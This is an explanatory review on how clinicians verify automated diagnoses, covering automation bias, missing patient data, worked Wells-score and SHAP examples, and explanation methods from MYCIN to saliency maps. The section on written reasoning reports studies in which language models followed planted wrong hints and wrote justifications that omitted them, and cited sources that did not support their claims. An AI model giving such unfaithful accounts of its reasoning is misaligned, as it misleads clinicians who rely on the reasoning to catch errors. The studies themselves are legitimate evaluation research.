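# Checking automated medical diagnoses: explanations, missing patient information and automation bias

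## What does it mean to check an automated diagnosis?

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician an assessment or recommendation about a particular patient. It might warn that a new prescription clashes with an old one, estimate the chance of a blood clot, mark a suspicious region on a mammogram, or list the diagnoses that could explain a set of symptoms. A few systems work without a clinician's review, such as one that screens people with diabetes for eye disease. With nearly all others, the clinician makes the final decision, and the software's developers and buyers rely on the clinician to notice its errors. Whether the clinician can do so depends on what information the software uses, what it reports, and what a person would need to know to find the mistake.

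### Four kinds of decision support

The simplest kind of system uses hand-written rules. A rule produces a warning when a few facts in the record, such as a new prescription and the patient's allergies, match a set condition. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) tested medical students on a simulated system that gave such warnings. Any alert appeared after the student entered a prescription, and it gave a general warning followed by the details. The student could then drop the medicine, or override the alert and give a reason.

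A statistical risk score takes a fixed list of facts about the patient, such as age or a laboratory result, weighs each one and produces a number or a probability. Some scores are short enough to work out on paper, but others are far too large. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (Amusa, Okunola and colleagues, 2026) describes Sepsis Watch, a neural network at Duke University that uses 86 variables to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and updates its prediction every five minutes.

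Image classifiers take a scan, photograph or microscope slide and output a probability for each category they can recognise. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) gives the example of a bone marrow cell that a model rates as 52% likely to be a plasma cell and 48% likely to be a precursor B-cell. The share of plasma cells helps doctors decide whether the patient has multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. But classifiers usually report only the most probable category, so a 52% result can look the same on screen as a near certainty. Other image systems don't name a disease and only mark a spot for the doctor to look at.

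Language models, AI systems that produce text, take a case description in ordinary words and return possible diagnoses, often with written reasoning. A risk score has a box for every fact it uses, so a person could see that one is empty. Language models have no fixed list of inputs. If a doctor leaves out an operation the patient had, nothing marks the gap unless the model's output happens to include a question about it.

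The most recent figures on how many clinicians use such tools come from the American Medical Association (AMA), a professional body for US doctors. In its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% of physicians reported using at least one AI application in their practice, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023. The AMA's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026), gives a figure of 81%, but that includes the 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered. Most of this use is not for diagnosis. While 39% of physicians used AI to summarise research and standards of care, 17% used it for "assistive diagnosis", up from 12% in 2024. The answers are self-reported, and the list of applications grew from 15 to 17 between the two surveys, which may explain a little of the rise. Because the survey asked about AI, it probably misses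 most prescribing alerts, which Lyell and colleagues listed in 2017 among the most common types of decision support that clinicians encounter.

### Inputs, inference and fit

A clinician can check an automated diagnosis by asking whether the inputs are correct and complete, whether the conclusion follows from them, and whether it fits the patient they are seeing. A diagnosis can pass any one of these checks and fail the others, and each check requires different knowledge.

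Checking the inputs requires comparing the values the software used with the patient's record. It often also requires information from outside the record, which can be out of date or missing care given at another hospital. Amusa and colleagues list missing, delayed and inconsistent vital signs and laboratory values among the problems that make prediction models perform worse once hospitals start using them.

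Checking the inference requires knowledge of the method. For a hand-written rule, that means reading the rule. For a neural network with 86 variables, nobody at the bedside can retrace the steps for one patient, so the model has to be checked by how well it has done on many others. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals were using before anyone had independently evaluated it. When researchers evaluated it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of the sepsis episodes, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Individual clinicians could not easily have discovered this because they see the alerts one patient at a time.

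A clinician also cannot check a model's stated confidence from a single case. Gitau calls a model well calibrated if it is right in about 70% of all the cases to which it assigns 70% confidence, so the clinician depends on somebody else having studied many cases. Often nobody has. A systematic review cited by Amusa and colleagues found that only about one in ten clinical prediction models undergoes external validation, a test on patients other than those used to develop the model.

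To check whether an automated diagnosis fits the patient, the clinician examines the person, hears the history, and compares the diagnosis with an independent view of what is wrong, including facts for which the software has no input. How much work this takes depends heavily on the output. Sánchez suggests that a doctor can check a marked region on an image by looking at it, whereas checking a fluent written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one from scratch. This is plausible, but Sánchez offers it as a hypothesis that still needs a direct test.

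Even a doctor who looks at the cells may not be able to tell whether the classifier is right. Experienced haematologists disagree about borderline plasma cells, as Gitau points out, and a diagnosis of myeloma requires abnormal plasma cells to make up at least 10% of the marrow. A doctor who overrules the classifier on a borderline cell may be applying a slightly different standard, and there is no agreed answer to show which of the two is wrong.

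### A worked example: the Wells score

Pulmonary embolism is a clot in the arteries of the lung. Doctors can judge how likely one is with the Wells score, which adds up points for seven items. A person can calculate it by hand, or a program can fill it in from the record. The points below come from *Suspected DVT*, a 2023 guideline summary by the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues clinical guidance in England. DVT, or deep vein thrombosis, is a clot in a deep vein, usually of the leg.

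A hypothetical patient has a heart rate of 110, is being treated for cancer and has had a blood clot before. The patient had an operation at another hospital three weeks ago, but the record the diagnostic program reads does not include it.

| Item | Points if present | From the record | With the operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical signs and symptoms of DVT | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Another diagnosis is less likely than embolism | 3 | 0 | 0 |
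| Heart rate above 100 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Immobilisation for more than 3 days, or surgery in the previous 4 weeks | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Previous DVT or embolism | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Coughing up blood | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cancer (on treatment, treated in the last 6 months, or palliative) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | | **4.0** | **5.5** |

In this two-level version of the score, a total of 4 or less means an embolism is "unlikely", and anything above 4 means it is "likely". The program reports 4.0 and "unlikely", but the correct answer is 5.5 and "likely".

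The label determines the next test. For an "unlikely" patient, NICE recommends a D-dimer, a blood test for fragments of broken-down clot. If the result is negative, the doctor stops any interim anticoagulant (a drug that prevents clotting) and considers other diagnoses. A "likely" patient goes straight to a CT scan of the lung arteries, or receives an anticoagulant while waiting for one. In the example, a positive D-dimer would still lead to the scan, perhaps a few hours late, but after a negative result the doctor would stop looking for a clot in a patient who should have had the scan.

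The program added the points correctly and applied the right cut-off, but one input was wrong, and the display gives little help in finding it. "Surgery: 0" may mean that the patient had no operation, that the record doesn't include one, or that the operation was too long ago to count. The lung score counts surgery in the previous 4 weeks, while the separate Wells score for leg clots, which NICE prints in the same summary, counts major surgery within 12 weeks. A major operation six weeks ago therefore adds a point to the leg score but nothing to the lung score. The doctor could settle the question in seconds by asking the patient, but the zero gives no particular reason to ask.

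Checking the inference still matters, because the Wells score exists in more than one version. *Comparison of VTE risk scores in guidelines for VTE diagnosis* uses a simplified version in which every item counts 1 point and a total of 2 or more means "likely". The same patient, with the same incomplete record, scores 3 on this version and is rated "likely" even without the operation. A clinician who sees only "embolism unlikely" cannot verify it without knowing which version the program uses.

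The Wells score also has an item on whether another diagnosis is less likely than embolism, which is worth 3 points and depends on the clinician's judgement. *A comparative analysis of the diagnostic performances of four clinical probability models* warns that this subjective item may reduce agreement between clinicians who score the same patient. A program that fills in the form must ask for that judgement or assume an answer, and a "yes" would raise this patient's total from 4.0 to 7.0. Other facts, such as age, are not in the Wells score at all, although the Geneva score, which serves the same purpose, gives a point for being over 65. Only a clinician who considers the whole patient can take such facts into account.

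### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on the output of an automated system (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, *Automation bias*, 2011). Lyell and colleagues use a fuller definition, in which the automated cue becomes a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", meaning that people rely on the output instead of checking it as they should.

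Two kinds of error can result. An error of commission is following wrong automated advice, as when the doctor accepts "unlikely", gets a negative D-dimer and sends the patient home. An error of omission is failing to act because the system gave no prompt. Suppose the hospital also had a program that warned of clots after surgery. With no operation on record, the warning would not appear, and a doctor who relied on it might not think of an embolism. Not doing something can also be an error of commission if the system wrongly advised against it, as when students in the prescribing experiment withheld a safe medicine because of a false alert.

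People make these errors partly because they do not look at the relevant information. In *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019) treat checking as an observable act, such as consulting a drug reference, and find that less checking is associated with more errors. But the 2017 paper cites experiments outside medicine in which some people followed wrong advice after viewing all the information they needed to reject it. Opening a drug reference or a patient's record is therefore weak evidence that someone checked the advice.

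The opposite of automation bias is algorithm aversion, which *The Current Status and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence in Bladder Cancer* describes as the tendency to ignore or reject AI recommendations even when they are correct. Any measure against automation bias has to take this into account, because a clinician who dismissed every output would never make an error of commission but would gain nothing from the software. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, a study of middle-ear infections, measured both failures in the same physicians and students.

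A high rate of rejection does not by itself mean aversion. At two Duke hospitals, an early-warning score produced 175,357 alerts in a year, and nurses ignored 86% of them. Amusa and colleagues think this was likely because the thresholds were so low that alerts went off for stable patients. If so, nurses were probably right to dismiss many of them.

### What a vignette study can show

Much of the evidence on automation bias comes from vignette studies, experiments in which clinicians judge written or simulated cases. Researchers know the right answer in these cases and can deliberately give wrong advice, which no hospital could do in the care of real patients. Lyell and colleagues gave 120 students nine scenarios, each with one unambiguous prescribing error, and varied whether the alerts were correct, incorrect or absent. The scenarios without alerts were essential as a baseline. Students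 missed about half of the errors in them, so only misses above that rate count as an effect of the incorrect alerts.

Such a study cannot measure how often these errors occur in practice. Sánchez makes this point about an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of the 40 test cases, far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and no woman's treatment depended on the readings. Such an experiment can show that wrong advice misleads radiologists, but the size of the effect in a screening clinic remains unknown.

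Vignette studies also hardly test whether clinicians would catch a wrong or missing input, such as the missing operation, by going to the patient. Participants can compare the advice with the written case and any materials supplied with it, but they cannot ask about surgery or notice a fresh scar. Clinicians might therefore catch more errors in real care than in these experiments. They might also catch fewer, because the students in the prescribing study were told that alerts were occasionally incorrect and that they should always double-check, and clinicians on a busy ward get no such reminder.

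The Swedish MASAI trial, which Sánchez also reviews, tested AI support in real care. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with AI support or to the standard reading by two radiologists, and found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without. This is strong evidence about what AI-supported screening detects as a whole, but it doesn't isolate what radiologists do when the AI is wrong.

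## How do systems show the basis of their assessments?

A program that reports "embolism unlikely" can also show the doctor an explanation. An explanation is whatever a system shows to account for its output, such as a rule, a list of points, a coloured patch on a scan or a paragraph of reasoning. It is faithful to the degree that it describes what actually produced the output. Faithfulness depends on how the software produces the explanation, and doctors can't judge it just by looking at the explanation, because an invented reason may sound as plausible as a true one.

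### Rule traces

MYCIN, a program built at Stanford University in the 1970s, used hand-written if-then rules to identify the bacteria causing serious infections and recommend antibiotics. It asked the doctor a series of questions, and the doctor could type WHY or HOW instead of answering.

In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues print a consultation in which MYCIN's fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY, and MYCIN displays the rule it is trying to apply. It has already established that the organism is rod-shaped, gram-negative (a staining result) and able to grow with or without oxygen. Under the rule, if the patient also did not catch the infection in hospital, there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of gut bacteria. When the doctor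 types WHY again, MYCIN displays the next rule up, which uses the family to identify the organism. The doctor then types HOW to ask where two of the facts came from. MYCIN derived the one about oxygen from another rule. For the staining result, it prints "You said so" and the number of the question the doctor had answered.

MYCIN could explain its conclusions because it recorded every goal it pursued and every rule it tried, including the condition on which a rule failed. Programmers built the rules from 60 standard parts, each with an English template, so the software could turn any rule into a sentence. It could also explain why it had not reached a particular conclusion. When a doctor asked why it had ruled out streptococcus, MYCIN displayed the only rule that could have identified the organism as streptococcus and showed that the rule had failed because it required a round organism.

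These traces are almost guaranteed to be faithful, since they come from the same rules and record as the conclusion. A doctor can use them to check both the inputs and the inference. Someone who had entered the wrong staining result could find the mistake in a few keystrokes.

The reasons behind the rules are missing, however. Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, discovered this when he tried to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules. One rule was not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to children under 8. The rule omitted the reason, which is that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, so a student could not work out when an exception might be justified. The order of the questions was often arbitrary too, because MYCIN tried rules in the order people had entered them. The ".8" is also easy to misread. According to Clancey,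 these numbers generally combined the strength of the evidence with how important it was to consider the disease when choosing treatment, so 0.8 did not mean "right in 80% of cases".

In *An Analysis of Physicians’ Attitudes*, Teach and Shortliffe asked 146 physicians to rate 15 possible requirements for a computer consultant, from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). The ability to explain its decisions ranked first, at 1.42, and never making an incorrect diagnosis ranked second to last, at −0.45. But the sample may not have been representative of physicians of the time. 85 had signed up for a course on medical computing at Stanford, and the other 61 were Stanford faculty or affiliated doctors, a group in which 41% of those approached replied.

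The survey also measured what physicians would accept, not whether explanations helped them find errors. Teach and Shortliffe concluded that a system should justify its advice in terms that are "understandable and persuasive". Persuasiveness is a questionable aim if doctors are supposed to catch the system's mistakes, because a persuasive justification makes wrong advice harder to spot.

### Point scores and other readable models

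A program that uses a point score, such as the Wells score, can explain its result by displaying the items and their points. Anyone can then redo the sum and see, for example, that surgery added no points.

Simple scores leave out some detail. UK hospitals use the National Early Warning Score 2 (NEWS-2) to detect patients who are getting worse, and a nurse can add it up on a paper chart. *Dynamic early warning scores for predicting clinical deterioration in patients with respiratory disease* points out that NEWS-2 has only two categories for the oxygen a patient breathes. A patient who needs a little extra oxygen therefore scores the same on that item as one who needs a great deal. The score also does not reflect whether the readings are improving or deteriorating.

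Some readable models keep more detail. A generalised additive model learns a separate curve for each input, such as one showing how risk changes with age, and adds up their values. People can inspect each curve separately. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana and colleagues (2015) used such a model to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, and found that asthma lowered the predicted risk.

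The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals tended to send pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment reduced their death rate. But a hospital that used the prediction to decide who could safely go home would have sent home patients who needed that care. Because the model was readable, its developers could see the asthma term and remove it. An opaque model trained on the same records could have learned the same pattern without anyone noticing.

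People needed medical knowledge to see that the asthma term was dangerous, because its curve looked like any other. Readable models let people see the numbers, but people have to check the study behind the model to find out whether those numbers suit a particular kind of patient.

### Attributions

When a model is too large to read, software can still estimate how much each input raised or lowered the output for one patient. These estimates are called attributions. One widely used method, SHAP, calculates them as Shapley values, which were developed in cooperative game theory to divide a payment fairly among players who earned it together. In a diagnostic model, SHAP treats the inputs as the players and divides among them the difference between this patient's output and the average output in a comparison group.

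Suppose that nothing is known about the patient, so that the best estimate is the group average. Now reveal the inputs one at a time and write down how far each one moves the estimate. The size of each move can depend on what came before it, so the Shapley value of an input is its average move over every possible order. For *n* inputs the formula is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

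The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out input *i*. The term v(S) is the model's average output when the inputs in S have this patient's values and the rest vary as they do in the comparison group. The attributions add up to the model's output for this patient minus its average output for the comparison group.

In a linear model, which multiplies each input by a fixed coefficient and adds the results, the order makes no difference and the formula shrinks to:

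attribution = coefficient × (patient's value − average value)

A hypothetical model might calculate a patient's percentage risk of deteriorating as −10 + 0.2 × age + 0.1 × heart rate + 5 × lactate. Lactate is a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen.

| Input | Coefficient | Average value | Patient's value | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age (years) | 0.2 | 60 | 50 | −2 |
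| Heart rate (per minute) | 0.1 | 80 | 110 | +3 |
| Lactate (mmol/L) | 5 | 2 | 4 | +10 |
| **Output** | | **20%** | **31%** | **+11** |

The doctor can see that lactate accounts for most of the raised risk. If the blood sample stood too long before the laboratory analysed it, which can raise the reading, the doctor knows to repeat the lactate test before acting on the 31%.

But an attribution also depends on the comparison group. If the developers had compared this patient with people in intensive care whose average lactate was 4, the attribution for lactate would be zero, even though the patient, the model and the 31% would be the same. A zero therefore means that the patient's value is typical of the comparison group, but a doctor could easily think it means the value is unimportant.

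Attributions can also draw attention away from a wrong input. Suppose a program displays attributions for the Wells score, and one in five patients in the comparison group gets the 1.5 points for recent surgery or immobilisation. For the patient whose operation is missing from the record, the attribution is 1.5 × (0 − 0.2) = −0.3, which would probably be a short bar near the bottom of a chart sorted by size. If the operation had been on record, the attribution would have been +1.2. The attribution describes the calculation correctly but gives the doctor almost no reason to look at the one input that is wrong. It also doesn't show whether somebody measured the value or the system filled it in.

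In more complicated models, the effect of one finding can depend on another, and an attribution may then not show how much the risk would change without that finding. For example, a model might add 10 points to the risk only if a patient has both a fever and low blood pressure. Suppose a patient has both and nobody in the comparison group has either. Whichever finding is added to the calculation first contributes nothing and the second contributes 10, so averaging over both orders gives each an attribution of +5. A doctor would naturally conclude that the risk would be 5 points lower without the fever, but it would be 10 points lower.

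The exact calculation is also impractical for large models. The 86 variables in Duke University's Sepsis Watch form more than 10²⁵ possible sets, so software has to estimate the values from a sample or use a shortcut suited to the type of model. LIME, another common method, fits a simple model to the opaque model's behaviour on cases similar to a single patient's, so its result is always an approximation. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, object that both methods show which inputs had the most influence but not what association the model has learned. In the pneumonia example, an attribution would show that asthma lowered one patient's predicted risk, but the doctor would still have to work out why.

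### Highlighted image regions

Image classifiers often come with a heat map, a coloured overlay that marks the parts of a scan that most influenced the diagnosis. One way to compute the map is to cover one patch of the image at a time and record how far the probability of the diagnosis falls. Gradient methods calculate how much the output would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. Grad-CAM, a popular method, uses the network's internal maps of where it has detected certain patterns. It weights each map by its effect on the diagnosis, adds the maps together and enlarges the result to fit the scan.

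A doctor can use a heat map to check which part of an X-ray influenced a system's diagnosis. If the highlighted area lies outside the lung, something is probably wrong with a diagnosis of pneumonia. In *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs*, Zech and colleagues (2018) used heat maps to help show that a network could identify which hospital an X-ray came from, partly from the metal markers that technicians place at the edge of the image.

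If the colour does lie on the lung, the doctor learns much less. *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) discusses a map that marks one area of a chest X-ray as evidence of pneumonia. The area contains a hazy patch that a radiologist would also take for pneumonia, along with part of the heart's border and a blood vessel. The map doesn't show which of these the network responded to, and a radiologist is likely to assume it was the patch.

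Some heat maps barely depend on the model they are meant to explain. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues took trained image networks and replaced their learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. A map that explains a network's decision should change markedly when this happens. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM did change, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM still produced nearly the same maps after the later layers had become random. These two methods mostly traced the edges of objects in the photograph, which look sensible to a person whatever the network is doing.

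Arun and colleagues (2021) ran similar tests on chest X-rays in *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*. They tested how well maps from eight methods located the abnormality, whether the maps changed when the network was randomized, and whether they stayed consistent when a network was retrained. Every method failed at least one test. Networks trained specifically to locate abnormalities did better at finding them, so a mark from such a system deserves more confidence than a heat map added to a classifier afterwards. Passing these tests shows only that the map depends on the network, and a doctor may still misunderstand it.

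### Written reasoning and citations

A language model can write out its reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before it gives a diagnosis. This looks like MYCIN's trace, but MYCIN printed the rules it had applied, while a language model generates its reasoning word by word, the same way it generates the diagnosis. The written steps can influence the diagnosis because the model processes them before producing it, but they may not, and other influences may never appear in the text.

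*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review of methods for grading such reasoning, calls faithfulness, or whether a model's explanation reflects how it reached its answer, the "clearest gap" in the field. It cites general research by Turpin and colleagues (2023), who steered models' answers with cues that the models' explanations never mentioned. Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) found that models also invented justifications after the fact when questions contained no planted cues, at rates that varied widely between commercial models.

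Afolabi and colleagues tested three commercial models, ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. In one experiment, the researchers added a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B" when B was wrong. Without hints, the models answered 86% to 92% correctly. With the wrong hint, ChatGPT chose the hinted answer 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint about half the time, while the other two models' explanations almost never did. The researchers' automated search for mentions may have missed a few subtle ones, but hardly enough to change these results.

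This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to check a diagnosis by reading the reasoning, because the text gives medical grounds for an answer that came largely from the hint. Doctors don't normally tell a model which option is correct, but they write things like "probably a chest infection" in a case description. Afolabi and colleagues did not test whether such remarks have the same effect. Some irrelevant cues have little effect. In another experiment, they always put the correct answer to the example questions in position B, and the models showed almost no tendency to choose B afterwards.

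The researchers' other main result is weaker than it looks. They blanked out the material behind one reasoning step at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of these deletions changed the answer, which they take as a sign that most steps play no real part. But exam cases usually contain several clues to the same diagnosis, and a good doctor would also keep the diagnosis after losing one of them. They also report that deletions corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they made right answers wrong. However, the correction rate is based on the 8 to 14 questions that each model had got wrong, and overall accuracy fell by 1 to 5 percentage points.

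Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, changed facts in questions and checked whether the models' reasoning reflected the changes. One question asked which drug prevents *acute* mountain sickness. After they replaced "acute" with "chronic", Llama-3.1-8B still wrote about acute mountain sickness and chose the same drug. Across 11 models whose reasoning they could read, 72.9% of such changes to age, sex, severity or a negated finding neither appeared in the reasoning nor altered the answer. Replacing parts of the reasoning with errors hardly affected accuracy, and asking for reasoning did not improve it.

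Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the altered questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them, so an unchanged answer was usually not a mistake. Some changes, such as a different age, may not have needed mentioning. Cases like the mountain sickness one, where the reasoning contradicts the question, are stronger evidence. The 11 models were small ones that anyone can download, and newer versions of the commercial models in both studies have since come out, so these rates may not hold for the systems doctors use now.

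Citations give doctors a different kind of check, because they can open the cited guideline and see whether it supports the claim without knowing how the model works. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu et al., 2025) found that, depending on the model, between about 50% and 90% of answers to medical questions were not fully supported by the sources they cited. Even with GPT-4o with web search, a strong system at the time, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported. A source can also support a general statement that does not apply to the patient, for example when the patient is pregnant and the guideline excludes pregnant women.

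Doctors may not read a system's reasoning closely. Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, watched 12 clinicians work through difficult written cases with a language model. The clinicians readily typed in detailed case information, but then skimmed the output for a single point that confirmed their view and moved on. They looked at the reasoning more critically when it was laid out visually, so that they could compare its parts at a glance. They also engaged more deeply after writing the model a formal note, as they would to a specialist. The study is too small to establish how common skimming is, but it suggests that a long, careful written argument may get no more scrutiny than a short one.

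### The dispute over explaining opaque models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks that developers of high-stakes systems should use models people can understand instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that an explanation that fully matched the model would be the model itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere, and the user doesn't know where. She also disputes that understandable models are generally less accurate. For tables of meaningful facts, such as age and laboratory results, she finds that they often predict about as well as opaque models if developers prepare the data carefully.

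This second claim matters most in practice, because if it is right, hospitals gain little from an opaque risk score. The claim is harder to apply to scans and free text, where the best systems are large neural networks. Rudin's group has built image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with stored examples, but nobody has built a language model that can take any case description and is also readable.

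Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, take Rudin's logical argument further. They define an explanation of an opaque model as a second, simpler model, and argue that this second model is either unfaithful or not known to be faithful. If it were known to be fully faithful, the first model would no longer be opaque. They want qualified experts to verify and certify systems' performance rather than rely on explanations, but accept that explanation tools help developers find faults.

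The argument conflates incomplete explanations with incorrect ones. The attributions in the lactate example omit a lot, but every number in them is correct for the stated comparison group. A partial explanation can be useful if the part it includes exposes the error.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam focus more on how doctors use explanations than on the logic. They think explanations of individual diagnoses give false assurance because people fill the gaps with whatever they themselves would have found convincing. They compare opaque models to medicines such as paracetamol, which doctors prescribe because there is evidence that it works, although its mechanism is only partly understood. They argue that hospitals should therefore rely on thorough validation with different groups of patients. Like Afroogh and colleagues, who include Ghassemi, they still think explanations are useful to developers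 and auditors.

Amann and colleagues (2020) argue for explanations in *Explainability for Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*. They point out that even a well-validated system is sometimes wrong, and that a doctor who disagrees with it needs a way to tell which of them is wrong. Without an explanation, the doctor can only follow the system's recommendation or ignore it. They also argue that patients cannot properly take part in decisions about their care if nobody can tell them what a recommendation is based on.

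Both sides are right, because validation and explanations reveal different errors. An explanation at the bedside would not have revealed how often the Epic Sepsis Model missed sepsis. But validation measures how often a system is wrong, not whether it is wrong about a particular patient. For the patient with the missing operation, the doctor needed to see that the program had treated the patient as having had no surgery, and where that information came from. A plain list of inputs with their dates and sources would show this for any model, opaque or readable, without describing how the model works. Experiments can test whether more ambitious explanations help doctors reject wrong advice.

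### What clinicians ask for

Mingels (2026) interviewed eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands for *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*. Most of them wanted above all to know whose data the developers had used to train the model, so that they could judge whether it suited the patient in front of them. One clinician asked whether a model trained only on patients with one stage of cancer spread would also work for the next stage. Another wanted to know whether the model excluded pregnant women or people with a high body mass index.

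Mingels cites a case in which doctors used a Dutch tool called INFLUENCE to help choose the initial treatment for breast cancer. Its developers had designed it to estimate the risk of recurrence in patients who had already finished treatment, so its recommendations were inadequate. An explanation of how the tool weighed each patient's facts would not have addressed this problem.

The clinicians also wanted figures they could use. Developers often report the area under the curve (AUC), a single number for how well a model separates patients with a condition from those without it. Several clinicians found it hard to base a decision on this number and preferred to see false positives and false negatives at the threshold where they would treat. One said they could work out what such measures meant, but could not tell straight away whether a result was good.

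Clinicians interviewed for an earlier study, *Clinician perspectives on how situational context and augmented intelligence design features impact* (2024), had similar wishes. The 12 clinicians worked through simulated sepsis cases with an early-warning score on the screen. None mentioned the score when they first analysed a case. When asked about it, they were unsure how to interpret or apply it, and wanted to know what went into it and how well it had performed in testing. They based their decisions on the clinical data.

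These requests are closer to validation than to explanations of single outputs, which seems to support Ghassemi and her colleagues, though Mingels steered the conversation towards that kind of information by asking participants to comment on three standard formats for documenting a model. Participants were also volunteers, and 18 of the 26 clinicians invited did not take part. People also may not know which information would help them spot an error, and Mingels notes that many of the clinicians seemed to lack a deep understanding of AI.

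Findings differ on how systems should present their assessments. Mingels's participants wanted a short summary with more detail on demand, and some of the AI experts wanted the system to display its uncertainty. The clinicians whom Rahdari and colleagues observed disliked both layered screens and probabilistic language. Participants also disagreed about how software should handle patients outside a model's intended range. Some of the AI experts wanted it to block predictions for these patients, but one clinician objected that some 72-year-olds are in better shape than their age suggests, and that the doctor should decide.

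## What does a system do when information it needs is missing?

When a diagnostic system lacks a fact about a patient, it can refuse to answer, ask for the fact, fill in an estimate, treat the absence as a clue, or answer as if nothing were missing. A refusal or a question shows the doctor that information is missing. The other three produce a diagnosis or a percentage that usually looks the same as one based on complete information.

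Software can only respond to a gap it can detect. A missing value is an input the system expects but does not have for a patient, such as an unfinished blood test, and it leaves an empty field. An omitted variable is a relevant fact the system has no field for, like age in the Wells score, so the system cannot detect that it is missing. Wrong entries are just as hard to detect. The "Surgery: 0" for the patient who had an operation at another hospital looks like a valid entry, so no method for handling missing values would apply to it.

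### Refusing to answer

PREDICT v3 estimates how likely a woman with early breast cancer is to survive, using facts such as her age, the size of the tumour and the number of lymph nodes it has reached. If a mandatory input is missing, it returns no estimate. Pilgram, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Learning and Machine Learning for Training Five-Year Survival Prognostic Models*, ran it on data from a trial of hormone treatments. In test samples of 1,514 women, it gave no estimate for 361 to 391 (about a quarter). The researchers had already filled some of the gaps by deduction, for example by inferring whether a tumour had the HER2 receptor from whether the woman had received trastuzumab, a drug that targets it.

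A clinic would probably see fewer refusals, because doctors can often look up or test for the facts that PREDICT requires but the trial data lacked. A refusal is then useful because it prompts the doctor to find the missing fact. It is much less useful when nobody can obtain that fact before the decision, because the doctor is left with no estimate.

The researchers also trained models that gave every woman an estimate. One was a random survival forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts patients with a series of questions, such as whether the tumour is larger than a certain size. If the answer is missing, a tree can use a question about a related input instead, or send the patient down a default branch. The forest's predicted survival was off by an average of 0.6 percentage points for women with the mandatory inputs and 1.4 points for women who had got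 no estimate from PREDICT. Its AUC was 0.76 for the first group and 0.73 for the second.

Pilgram and colleagues describe such differences as very small. But only 187 of the 7,563 women in the trial data died of breast cancer during the study period, so a group of about 375 refused patients would contain about nine deaths, too few to tell how much the missing information reduced accuracy.

### Filling in a value

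Imputation means filling in a missing value with an estimate, often the average among other patients. Suppose a program predicts the risk of a blood clot by logistic regression. This method adds up the weighted inputs as a linear model does, and then converts the total, *z*, to a probability:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

For a hypothetical patient, everything except one missing input adds up to −2.0. The missing input is whether the patient recently had surgery. It has a coefficient of 1.5, and 20% of the patients in the program's data had recent surgery.

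| Recent surgery | Calculation | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | z = −2.0 + 1.5 = −0.5 | 38% |
| No | z = −2.0 | 12% |
| Filled in with the average, 0.2 | z = −2.0 + 1.5 × 0.2 = −1.7 | 15% |
| Unknown, 20% chance of "yes" | 0.2 × 37.8% + 0.8 × 11.9% | 17% |
| Unknown, 60% chance of "yes" | 0.6 × 37.8% + 0.4 × 11.9% | 27% |

Filling in the average treats the patient as having had one-fifth of an operation. This gives a risk of 15%, which is slightly too low even if the patient is typical of the group. Among 100 such patients, the 20 or so who had the operation would have a risk of 38% and the other 80 a risk of 12%, for an average of 17%. The figures differ because the logistic curve bends, so the risk at the average input differs from the average risk.

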